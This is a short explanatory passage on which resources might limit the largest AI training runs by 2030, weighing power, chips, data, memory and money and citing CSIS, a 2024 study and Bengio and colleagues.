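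Some of the disagreement is regional. CSIS and the 2024 study looked at American power supply, while Chinese developers have ample electricity and too few chips. A developer that can spread training across countries is also less limited by power than one that needs a single American site.

The binding constraint also depends on what is being forecast. A shortage of text limits pretraining but not necessarily reinforcement learning, and a shortage of memory limits the number of users a company can serve more than the size of its largest training run. Bengio and colleagues, who consider capabilities as a whole, think progress by 2030 could plausibly slow because of data or energy, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically because AI speeds up research.

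Money now looks more likely than power to limit the largest training run in 2030. Data center sites have grown faster than the 2024 study assumed, while the cost of staying on trend rises from tens of billions of dollars to hundreds of billions. Chips could still be the limit if AI revenue keeps growing fast enough to pay for such clusters, because new chip factories take four to five years to build and any that will supply chips in 2030 must already be under way.
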